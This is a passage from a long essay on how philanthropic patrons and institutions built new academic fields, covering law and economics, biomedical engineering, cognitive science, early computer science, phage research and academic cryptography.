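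Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, with private money from the start. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes this history, drawing mainly on an account by the political scientist Steven Teles. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for a private foundation, the Volker Fund, to pay to bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago. The field offered plenty of easy work. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that he got tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy, as elsewhere, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

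Henry Manne did more than anyone else to spread these ideas beyond Chicago. He ran seminars lasting several weeks in which law professors learned economics, and others in which economists learned law. In 1974, at the University of Miami, he founded the subject's first research centre, which later moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University. He also set up a fellowship that paid for economics students to take a law degree. Sixteen of its thirty-three fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

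Manne's best-known project was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which began in 1976. He funded it largely with donations from companies and pro-business foundations. He once wrote to eleven large corporations asking for $10,000 each, stressing what the course might mean for antitrust law, and all eleven paid within weeks. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. Their teachers included eminent economists of different political views, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

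The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative foundation that had learned about law and economics from Manne, began to fund programmes and centres in the field at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin gave money to Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. The spending was modest. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989. Teles calls the result the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

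### What the course did to judges' rulings

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares judges who all took Manne's economics course, but in different years. Comparing them with judges who never took it would prove little, because judges who choose to study economics may already be more conservative. The paper measures how much each judge's decisions changed after the course, and subtracts the change over the same period among colleagues on the same court who had already attended or had yet to attend. This comparison is more reliable because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. It also helps that the course was so popular until the late 1980s that organisers admitted applicants first come, first served, so some judges had to wait for a later session.

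After the course, appeals court judges became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. They also used more economics vocabulary in their opinions, by about half a standard deviation before 1987, though this effect faded. In the trial courts, the chance that a convicted defendant went to prison rose by about 6 percentage points. For drug crimes, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant; Friedman had argued for legalising drugs in his lectures.

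The result for the agencies is the least secure of these. In some versions of the analysis, judges had begun to turn against the agencies before taking the course, and Ash and colleagues acknowledge that some may have enrolled because their views were changing. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The 2022 working paper also reported laxer antitrust enforcement and more conservative rulings in economic cases, but the abstract of the published article mentions neither. The antitrust estimate is based on only about 100 cases.

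Ash and colleagues also estimate that the two-week course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They start from a cautious estimate that attendance raised the probability of a conservative vote in an economic case by 0.05. Multiplying this by the 40 per cent of appeals judges who attended gives 0.02, compared with a total rise of 0.2. The estimate is rough because the 0.05 comes from a database that covers only 5 per cent of cases, but even a much smaller effect would be remarkable for such a short course.

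### The patrons' tools

Both sets of patrons paid for people to move from one subject into another. Weaver gave research grants to physicists and chemists, and Manne offered fellowships and short courses. Law and economics was much cheaper, partly because the grants in biology had to cover instruments, which legal scholars do not need. The $4.45 million that the conservative foundations spent over five years in the 1980s would have covered only a little over two years of Weaver's original budget, even before adjusting for half a century of inflation.

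Weaver relied on existing universities to employ his grantees, while Olin paid for centres named after the new subject. The Whitaker and Sloan foundations built up university programmes in biomedical engineering and cognitive science, and private donors paid for the first bioethics institutes. A centre gives a subject a visible home and a model that rival universities can copy. But a field also needs things that only its members can provide, such as the phage group's agreement on which organisms to use.

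Manne also created demand for economics in law schools, which have more reason to teach it if their graduates will argue before judges who think in economic terms. The John A. Hartford Foundation did something similar for geriatrics, the medical care of old people. It worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing examinations, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012, the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million.

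A patron also needs a way to end its support. Weaver could move on because government and industry had begun to pay for molecular biology. Otherwise, the foundation would have had to choose between supporting the field indefinitely and letting it shrink.

### Steering, dependence and convenient ideas

In 1934 Raymond Fosdick, who had reorganised the Rockefeller Foundation, warned its trustees about steering research. If a foundation announces an interest in astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions will "develop a zeal" for it. Henry Dakin, a biochemist the foundation consulted that year, thought the whole approach was wrong and asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". Weaver kept his plan, and the reserve for unpredictable opportunities only partly answered Dakin's objection.

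Dependence on donors did more obvious harm elsewhere in the conservative legal movement. In the 1970s conservatives set up regional public-interest law firms that relied on local businessmen for support. These businessmen tended to abandon free-market principles when government intervention helped their own companies, and the firms achieved little. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz for the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's donors, criticised nearly all of the movement's legal work. Many donors changed their approach, and a second generation of firms won important cases in the Supreme Court. Teles concludes that successful patrons fund a variety of projects and learn from the results, and that they often do better to trust their own judgement of people than to rely on narrow measures of success.

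Law and economics also suited its donors. Its early scholars were generally sceptical of regulation, unions and aggressive antitrust enforcement, as were many large companies. The judges' course had liberal lecturers, but George Priest, who regularly taught on it, recalled that Manne gave them topics "far from familiar to them" or harmless ones such as supply and demand. The course stayed within mainstream economics, so the donors' influence lay in which parts of economics the judges heard most about. Muehlhauser argues that neoliberalism, the wider revival of free-market economics, prospered partly because its policies benefited rich companies and individuals, and he warns that its advocates' strategy may not work for ideas without such natural backers.

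### Would the fields have grown anyway?

Muehlhauser concludes from these and other cases that the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and centres, often work. But he stresses that most of his case studies were quick and impressionistic, and he spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He chose cases partly because good sources were available, so his sample probably favours successes.

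Molecular biology would probably have grown more slowly without the Rockefeller Foundation. Academic scientists had few other sources of research money in the 1930s, and the foundation's Warren Weaver funded a combination of subjects that existing departments were not organised to support. But other people had the same idea, and government money would have arrived after the war anyway. The foundation may have sped up the field's development by several years, but no study has measured this.

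The foundation's later work on rice is a useful comparison because so few plant scientists were interested in rice beforehand. When the programme began in 1984, nobody had made a DNA map of the plant, and the foundation had to persuade some reluctant laboratories to study it. Researchers had a map by 1988, and by 2000 rice was central to plant molecular biology. The grants are more likely to have sped up the research in this case, although the account comes from the foundation's own archive.

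In law and economics, there is much better evidence that a patron changed judges' behaviour than that patrons made the academic field grow. Teles thinks the subject was already entering the legal mainstream when Olin began to pay for centres at the elite schools. Manne's seminars for professors may have mattered more, but nobody has studied them the way Ash and colleagues studied the judges' course. Even that course no longer had a significant effect on the use of economic language when the comparison included judges who never took it, apparently because those judges were picking up the language in other ways.

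## How do new fields win university departments?

The Olin Foundation's centres put economics into law schools that already had professors, students and a steady income. A new department is harder to establish, because the university must pay its professors long after any grant runs out, and other departments usually want the same posts. In the late twentieth century, two American foundations supported new interdisciplinary subjects. The Whitaker Foundation funded biomedical engineering, which now has departments at dozens of universities. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded cognitive science, the study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others. Cognitive science has journals, a society and many degree programmes, but hardly any departments.

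### Whitaker's money

Biomedical engineers develop technology such as mechanical heart pumps and tools for image-guided surgery. American universities began teaching the subject in the 1960s and 1970s, but according to *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023), students still specialised in an older branch of engineering, such as electrical or mechanical. Several of the early programmes were divisions of medical schools. William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins University, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006) that even after the 1970s there was a sense that biomedical engineering was not "a bona fide field". The main federal science agencies had been rejecting research proposals in it.

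Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who had built a large electrical connector company, died in 1975. He and his wife Helen left $131 million to the Whitaker Foundation, and he suggested that it spend everything within forty years of his death. In 1991 its leaders committed to doing so. They abandoned the usual practice of giving away about 5 per cent of assets a year and refused proposals to work overseas or on particular diseases. During the stock market boom of the 1990s they awarded as much as $60 million a year. By the time the foundation closed in June 2006, it had awarded $825 million, more than six times the original bequest.

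Much of this money went to people. Miller and colleagues count research grants to 1,500 junior faculty members, fellowships for 400 graduate students, and 110 awards of $1 million each for hiring professors. The foundation also made large Leadership Awards, which required the university to put its new department inside the engineering school and the department to develop a serious undergraduate curriculum. The professors would therefore have their own students and work under a single dean.

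Whitaker also required universities to match its money, or come close, in the hope that they would keep paying after it had closed. Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering* reports that the foundation gave $14 million in 2001 and the university added $18 million. Boston used the grant to help put up a building and to hire twelve professors. Their main jobs were in biomedical engineering, and they had secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics and ophthalmology. In most interdisciplinary programmes, by contrast, the professors' main jobs are in the older departments.

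Buildings took a large share of some grants. The University of Michigan announced a $10 million award, including $8 million for constructing a new building and renovating space next to it. In the last round of building grants, five universities shared $17 million. A university that has just paid for half of a building is unlikely to close the department inside it, though none of these sources tests how much the buildings mattered.

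### How many of the departments were Whitaker's doing?

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* counts 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and 80 later. The Chronicle credits the Whitaker Foundation with spurring 30 departments, while Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) says the foundation's awards had enabled 38 universities to establish one. If these estimates are roughly right, Whitaker helped fund between half and two-thirds of the 58 new departments.

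The other universities started departments without such a grant. Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, thought they were following the example of those that had one. They may also have been responding to federal money. In 2000 Congress created a national institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering, which was to award $270 million in 2006. Miller and colleagues think the foundation's work probably helped bring about the institute, so the two influences are hard to separate.

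Shu Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that without Whitaker the field would have needed another twenty years to get as far. He was well placed to judge, but his university and Brody's were the first two to receive Leadership Awards. The number of departments tripled in about fifteen years after three decades of slow growth, which is better evidence than either man's opinion and suggests that the foundation saved the field a good deal of time.

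Employers had not been asking for biomedical engineers. Companies and hospitals gave the work to engineers with other degrees, and *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers* concludes that in this field the supply of graduates shaped the demand for them. By 2006 some researchers worried that Whitaker had trained more people than the market could absorb, and Katona admitted to "some worries" too. The foundation's staff pointed to a government forecast that bioengineering jobs would grow by 31 per cent through 2012, against 14 per cent for all jobs.

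In 2012 CNN Money called biomedical engineering the best job in America, and according to *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* this led more students to choose it. By 2018 there were 118 undergraduate programmes in the United States. Yet in 2023 Miller and colleagues still felt the need to explain why a company should hire a biomedical engineer rather than a chemical, electrical or mechanical one. A department can apparently survive by attracting students who expect good jobs, even when employers are not yet sure what the degree is for.

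Whitaker prepared for its exit as carefully as Weaver had at the Rockefeller Foundation. From the mid-1990s its officers talked to other funders about taking over, and both the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute later made grants in the field.

### Sloan and the six disciplines

Researchers at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and La Jolla had different names for the new study of the mind. The psychologist George Miller (2003) writes in *The cognitive revolution* that the name "didn't really matter until 1976". The Sloan Foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They called this effort "cognitive science".

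Lobbying partly shaped the boundaries of cognitive science. In 1977 Miller learned that a Sloan Foundation staff member, after talking to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was thinking of recommending that the foundation fund artificial intelligence (AI) instead. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers and that AI was only part of a larger movement. Sloan was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so the argument was well received. Miller named six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. He considered the first three central and called the division into six "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward".

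A committee from these disciplines met once, in Kansas City, to prepare a report on the state of the field in 1978. The members each knew their own subject and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours, the experts in one discipline became unwilling to judge another, so each summarised their own, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" the report. Its one diagram placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and connected eleven of the fifteen possible pairs, those that already had a joint area of research, such as psycholinguistics.

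Sloan then made grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Howard Gardner's history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*, puts the foundation's total commitment at about $20 million, a fortieth of what Whitaker awarded, unadjusted for inflation. The grants largely achieved this aim. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years, and Miller thought many scholars became more familiar with other disciplines and more tolerant of them. But the foundation did not follow up the programme.

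A small Sloan grant helped Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell's medical school, start what became cognitive neuroscience. Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that the McDonnell and Pew foundations later put up $12 million for the field, including $1.2 million to each of six institutions.

More than sixty universities in North America and Europe have set up cognitive science programmes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science*. These programmes offer degrees but usually borrow their teachers from departments. At Northwestern University, for example, students need fourteen courses for the major. Only two of the required courses are specifically for cognitive science students, and the programme has half of one faculty post to itself (Goldrick 2025, *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*).

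### What happened to cognitive science?

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Rafael Núñez and colleagues (2019) tried to measure whether the six disciplines had merged into one, using two indicators from publications and two from universities.

They first looked up the affiliations of authors on 1,020 articles published since 2000 in *Cognitive Science*, the main journal of the Cognitive Science Society. Most worked in psychology. For the citation indicator, they checked which journals *Cognitive Science* cited and which cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014. Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated both lists.

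The university indicators covered professors and students. According to *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), the study recorded the subject of each professor's doctorate in the only four cognitive science departments that granted PhDs. Psychology was again overrepresented, and the mix of other subjects varied widely between departments. None of the professors had a background in anthropology.

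The study then compared the requirements of all 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science in 2018. More than half of the required coursework was explicitly about cognitive science at only eight of them (24 per cent). The share was a quarter or less at eighteen (55 per cent), and seven (21 per cent) let students graduate without a course labelled as cognitive science. No course was compulsory at all 33, and no discipline appeared in the core requirements of more than 80 per cent of the institutions.

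Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had never become a coherent discipline and that psychology had largely absorbed it. In their view, this happened because researchers in the other disciplines gradually lost interest in the founding idea that thinking is a kind of computation, not because psychologists forced them out. They thought the work of cognitive psychologists still fitted that idea best.

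### The replies

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's other journal, published eleven commentaries. Hardly any denied that psychologists dominated the field. They mostly argued about whether the study's methods were sound and whether a lack of unity counts as failure.

*What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019) criticized the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues, which used hierarchical clustering. This method sorts journals into a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar ones. Each journal ends up on one branch, so the tree cannot show that a journal has links to five disciplines. Schunn added that authors trained in psychology will mostly cite psychology, so the method will tend to put their journals on the psychology branch whatever they write about. Even so, he noted that between 2000 and 2014 the core cognitive science journals had formed a tighter cluster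 and moved further from the traditional psychology journals. These are good objections, but they affect only one of the four indicators.

Schunn also defended the differences between departments. No department can be good at six disciplines at once, and departments compete for students and money, so it makes sense for one to concentrate on linguistics and another on neuroscience. If they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all. But he thought the field might do better to call itself "cognitive sciences", in the plural.

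Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argued that the founders had never wanted a single theory. When she asked two of them, Don Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition, and Allan Collins said he had not thought about the question. Gentner's best example of the benefits of pluralism is connectionism, which models thinking with artificial neural networks. When it appeared in the 1980s, most cognitive scientists assumed that the mind works with symbols. The journal and the conference accepted connectionist papers anyway, and after fierce debates the field had a broader idea of what a mental representation could be.

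Norman and Collins were remembering events of forty years earlier, and not every founder shared their view. George Miller had written in 2003 that he still couldn't resist the "original dream of a unified science", although by then he too preferred the plural "cognitive sciences". So some founders seem to have wanted unity, while others mainly wanted better conversations.

Gentner agreed that psychology had become too dominant. She cited figures from Richard Cooper, who studied which disciplines authors named (they could name more than one) when they submitted papers to *Cognitive Science*. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, the share naming psychology fell slightly, from 78.0 to 70.7 per cent, but the share naming AI or computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. She thought reviewers were partly responsible because they insisted on experiments with human subjects, even for papers about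 computer models.

In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) rejected the criteria altogether and said that the field was thriving in both research and education. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) found much more variety in the society's second journal, where 13 of the 42 special topics published by 2018 had drawn on anthropology. But she was less sure than McShane and colleagues about education, and conceded that the results on professors and curricula would not "raise the spirits" of anyone committed to the field.

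Núñez and colleagues replied that several disciplines can contribute to a field without forming a cohesive whole. They called such a field multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary, and argued that cognitive science has been multidisciplinary from the start. Their reply addresses some of the criticism, but not Gentner's claim that staying multidisciplinary was the right choice.

Later evidence mostly supports them on psychology. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) examined articles published between 2012 and 2022. Psychology departments supplied 57 per cent of first authors in two leading cognitive science journals and 59 per cent in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Eight of the ten most common keywords were the same in the two fields. Affiliation is a crude measure, though, since about four in ten first authors in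 the psychology journal came from other departments.

In a 2025 blog post, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini went further than Núñez and concluded that there is no such science as cognitive science. He pointed out that it still has almost no departments, and invited colleagues to say "mind sciences" instead. Goldrick argued the same year for better teaching, with introductory courses in which students practise moving between disciplines and advanced courses in which they have to combine them.

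### Computer science in the 1960s

Computer science won its departments without an equivalent of the Whitaker Foundation. Purdue founded the first in the United States in 1962, and Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology followed in 1965. Companies and government agencies were buying computers faster than they could find people to program them, and students knew that programmers were in demand. Manufacturers also wanted trained users, and in the 1950s IBM had offered universities discounts of up to 60 per cent on one of its machines if they taught courses in computing. The Defense Department also helped by paying for large research groups at a few universities, including Carnegie and Stanford.

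The first computer science departments opened before anyone had settled what the subject was. In 1967 Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon, all at Carnegie, wrote to the journal *Science* to answer people who doubted that computer science existed. One objection they listed was that a computer is only an instrument, like a thermometer, and instruments do not have their own sciences. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, published a full model curriculum in 1968, six years after Purdue founded its department.

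The first computer science professors had degrees in mathematics, engineering and other older subjects, much as most cognitive science professors have a background in another field. But computer science soon had enough departments to form the kind of internal labour market that Stephen Turner describes, while cognitive science still has too few.

### What separates the cases

Demand for graduates largely explains why computer science won departments, but only partly explains why biomedical engineering did. Employers were desperate for programmers, but nobody was advertising for biomedical engineers in 1991. Still, both subjects could offer a degree that students expected to lead to a job. Cognitive science led to no obvious profession, and students who wanted to study the mind could already take psychology.

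An agreed curriculum seems to be more a result of having a department than a precondition for one. Computer scientists wrote theirs after the first departments had opened, and Whitaker required universities to develop one in return for its funding. Cognitive science programmes mostly had to assemble their degrees from courses that other departments taught for their own students. That may be why the 33 curricula have so little in common, although disagreement about the subject itself must also have contributed.

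Control over hiring is probably the most important difference. Whitaker paid for professors and insisted on departments that could replace them when they left. Sloan required people in different disciplines to talk to one another, which they could do without their departments giving up any posts. When a psychologist who teaches in a cognitive science programme retires, the psychology department usually chooses the successor, and it has every reason to choose the best psychologist. Over several decades, this could push a field towards its largest contributing discipline, even if nobody intended it.

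Three cases are too few to prove this, and the foundations differed in other ways. Whitaker had about forty times as much money to spend as Sloan, and biomedical engineering fitted inside a single school, whereas the six disciplines of cognitive science were spread across several. Sloan might have failed to get departments even if it had asked for them. Control over hiring also does not guarantee a balance of disciplines. The four PhD-granting departments of cognitive science could choose their own professors and still appointed a disproportionate number of psychologists.

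## How do researchers in a new field come to share standards and journals?

A new field can go for years without settling its boundaries, as computer science did when it opened departments before agreeing on a curriculum. Researchers find it harder to work without agreeing on when to believe a result. Phage researchers, who studied viruses that infect bacteria, began to reach such agreement in 1944 by working on the same seven viruses. Cryptographers reached it in the 1980s with a mathematical definition of security, and in the late 1990s they helped choose a standard cipher by trying to break one another's designs.

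### Seven viruses and one bacterium

Phages appealed to the physicist Max Delbrück, a Rockefeller Foundation grantee, because they are simple and multiply fast. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later some 200 come out. Delbrück hoped that learning how this happens would reveal what a gene is. The microbiologist Salvador Luria, who began working with him in 1941, later recalled that probably nobody else was interested in phages for that reason.

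Phage researchers had mostly used phages they isolated themselves and grew in their own strains of bacteria. If one laboratory counted 100 new particles per infected cell and another counted 200, nobody could tell whether someone had made a mistake or the viruses were different. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty" in 1944. Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. If two laboratories then got different counts for the same phage, they knew the viruses were not the reason.

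The treaty would have had little effect if newcomers had ignored it. In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phages at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and he was the main instructor for the first three years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people, who went home with the same techniques and the same viruses. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, since people who took the course were likely to be interested in phages already. Delbrück also organised phage meetings. Eight people came to the first, in 1947, but hundreds attended the annual meetings that Cold Spring Harbor held from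 1950 to 1981.

Besides the treaty, the plaque assay helped phage research take off. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who gave the assay more credit than any other single factor. In this test, a researcher dilutes a sample of phages and spreads it over a layer of bacteria. Each phage kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot, so counting the spots gives the number of phages. If a sample diluted a million times leaves 50 spots, the undiluted sample contained about 50 million phages. The assay was older than the treaty, but its counts became much more useful once researchers were all counting the same phages.

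### What the T phages could not show

Delbrück and Luria had also been lucky in their choice of bacterium. In 1943 they published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to phages. If contact with phages causes resistance, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant cells. If resistance comes from chance mutations before contact, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutant that appears eight doublings before the end leaves 256 descendants, while one that appears two doublings before the end leaves four. The variance between separate cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498, compared with 3.8 to 27 for repeated samples from a single culture, so the mutations had occurred before the bacteria met the phages.

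Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that strain B happened to have no working CRISPR system. CRISPR is a form of immunity that lets bacteria acquire resistance after exposure to a virus, and about half of all bacteria have it. The results would probably have been much less clear in a strain with CRISPR. But researchers who used only strain B could not have discovered this form of immunity.

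A more immediate drawback of the T phages was that biologists could not learn about lysogeny from them, as Bertani (2004) notes in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*. In lysogeny, a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to the bacterium's descendants along with its genes. Many other phages can do this, but the T phages generally kill the bacteria they infect. Bertani thinks that restricting materials and techniques helps laboratories work together but delays some discoveries if they take it too far.

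The breakthrough came from André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. He met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and, according to the National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, found the atmosphere stimulating, but he never took the course. He began working on lysogeny in about 1949, with a different bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*. In 1950, according to *Lysogenic Induction*, he and his colleagues exposed it to ultraviolet light, and the whole culture burst, releasing hundreds of phages per cell. Researchers soon found a phage in another strain of *E. coli*, K-12, that responded to ultraviolet light in the same way, and Delbrück himself was among the first to work on it. The treaty may have delayed American work on lysogeny by a few years, but it did not stop researchers from taking up the subject later.

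Other effects have lasted much longer. In *Completing the BASEL phage collection to unlock hidden diversity for systematic exploration*, Humolli, Piel and colleagues (2025) credit the few standard phages with many major breakthroughs but call their limited diversity "a severe limitation" for anyone who wants to use phages as medicines. Wild *E. coli* have a dense coat of sugar chains, which the K-12 laboratory strain has lost. When Humolli and colleagues restored the coat, T4, T5 and T7 could no longer infect the bacteria. They also found whole groups of phages that nobody had isolated with a laboratory strain, some of them apparently common in nature. Their remedy is a larger standard collection of 106 phages from more than 30 genera.

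### Cryptography leaves the agencies

Until the 1970s most expert cryptographers worked for governments and could not publish, whereas phage researchers could mail their viruses to one another. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient has the private key to decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon devised a practical version, RSA. In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports.

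The first CRYPTO conference took place in Santa Barbara in August 1981, and dblp's *1st CRYPTO 1981* lists it as a workshop of the same engineering society, the IEEE. Its programme, which appears in *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, included a panel on dividing responsibility between national and commercial security. Diffie chaired the panel, and one of the speakers came from the NSA.

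By the following summer there were so many meetings on cryptography that someone needed to coordinate them. *Accounts of IACR Formation*, which reprints reports from the time, describes how David Chaum opened CRYPTO '82, the conference he had organised, by proposing an international organisation. By the last day, a committee of seven had met and given the organisation a working title, the International Association for Cryptologic Research. It aimed only to schedule conferences and publish a bulletin about them. Chaum was the only committee member with a university address. The other six were four people from companies, one from a national laboratory, and the historian David Kahn. The association launched the *Journal of Cryptology* in 1988, when the field already had an annual conference on each side of the Atlantic and a steady supply of authors and referees.

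### Security as a guessing game

These meetings gave cryptographers a place to present their ciphers, but cryptographers also needed to define what made a cipher secure. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) showed that the obvious definition, that nobody without the private key can recover the message, was too weak, because a cipher can meet it and still reveal part of the message. For example, a scheme for playing poker by telephone leaked a bit of information about the hidden cards. RSA in its original form also always encrypts the same message in the same way, so an attacker who knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches.

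Goldwasser and Micali proposed a stricter test, which cryptographers now usually describe as a game:

1. The receiver creates a pair of keys and publishes the encryption key.
2. The attacker, who knows that key, chooses two messages of the same length.
3. A referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

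The attacker's advantage is |Pr(correct) − 1/2|. Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0. Someone who attacks the original form of RSA is always right, so their advantage is 1/2. An attacker who is always wrong also has an advantage of 1/2, because reversing every guess would make them all correct.

Suppose an attacker plays 10,000 times and guesses correctly 5,100 times. The probability of being correct is about 0.51, so the advantage is 0.01. Even an advantage this small can be harmful. If a sender encrypts the same answer 10,000 times and the attacker's errors are independent, the majority of the guesses will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Goldwasser and Micali measured the difference between how often the attacker answers "first message" when that is true and when it is false. In this example those rates might be 51 and 49 per cent, a difference of 0.02, which is twice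 the advantage.

A cipher passes the test if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/*k*, 1/*k*² or 1 over any other power of *k* as the key length *k* grows. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a cipher that passes also hides every kind of partial information about the message, a property they called semantic security. In 1999, Dodis and Ruhl wrote in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* that these two definitions were still the most widely used.

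### From an attack to a hard problem

A cipher that always encrypts a message the same way cannot pass this test, so Goldwasser and Micali designed one that uses random numbers. The receiver multiplies two large primes, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number, divides the square by the product and sends the remainder. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by another published number before dividing, one that is not the remainder of any square.

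If the primes are 3 and 7, their product is 21 and the published number could be 5. The sender can then encrypt a 0 as 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 as 5, 17 or 20. The receiver divides the encrypted number by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit is 0, and a remainder of 2 means it is 1. Anyone can factor 21, but when the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups apart without knowing the primes. The cipher is wasteful because each bit of the message becomes a number about as long as the product.

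The security proof is a reduction, which turns any successful attack into a method for solving the hard problem. Suppose two messages differ in 100 bits, and the frequency with which an attacker answers "first message" differs by 0.02 between their encryptions. If the first message is changed into the second one bit at a time, that frequency must change by at least 0.0002 in at least one of the 100 steps. To find out which group an unknown number belongs to, a solver puts it in the position of the bit that changes at that step, encrypts the other bits as usual, and sees how the attacker responds. Multiplying the unknown number by a new random square doesn't change its group, so the solver can repeat the test until the answer is reliable.

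If nobody can solve the hard problem efficiently, nobody can break the cipher efficiently. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that nobody had proved the problem to be hard. But mathematicians had struggled with some problems in number theory for centuries, while nobody has tried to break a new cipher for that long.

### Can a proof of security mislead?

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that security proofs in cryptography are often of limited relevance and lead to confusing papers. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out some kinds of attack. They would keep the proofs but call them "arguments", because people outside the specialty tend to accept a proof without reading it.

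Their best example is Bluetooth. In one of its modes, two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other a point on a curve. Each then displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers match, which should expose any tampering. Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security for this mode in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found that the devices calculated the number from only one of each point's two coordinates. An intruder could set the other coordinate to zero without changing the number, and a quarter of the time both devices would end up with a key that the intruder knew. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, so it did not quite describe the protocol the devices used.

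A proof can also be correct but too weak to be useful. Suppose the attack in the example above takes one second. To detect a difference of 0.0002, the solver would have to run it more than 25 million times, which would take over nine months. The proof therefore rules out a one-second attack only if nobody can solve the hard problem in nine months. Koblitz and Menezes call this a tightness gap, and it can make a guarantee meaningless for keys of practical length.

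Goldreich (2006) gave the angriest reply in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling the criticism "reactionary" and "utterly wrong". He argued that most sciences study nature, but a cryptographer has an opponent who sees the finished design and looks for whatever its designer failed to imagine. He therefore considered the designer's intuition a poor guide. His example was zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They seem intuitively impossible for hard problems, yet cryptographers have proved that they exist if some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. He thought a simple assumption like that was much easier to judge than a complicated system.

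Goldreich makes a strong case for using proofs, but Koblitz and Menezes had mostly complained about how people interpret them. The theorist Richard Lipton, in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), joked that he might lose his "theory membership card" for saying Koblitz had made some serious points. The Bluetooth case supports both sides. Lindell would have caught the flaw if he had modelled the devices more exactly, and other people might have found it sooner if they had not believed he had proved the protocol secure. The *Journal of Cryptology* published the criticism, which is to the field's credit.

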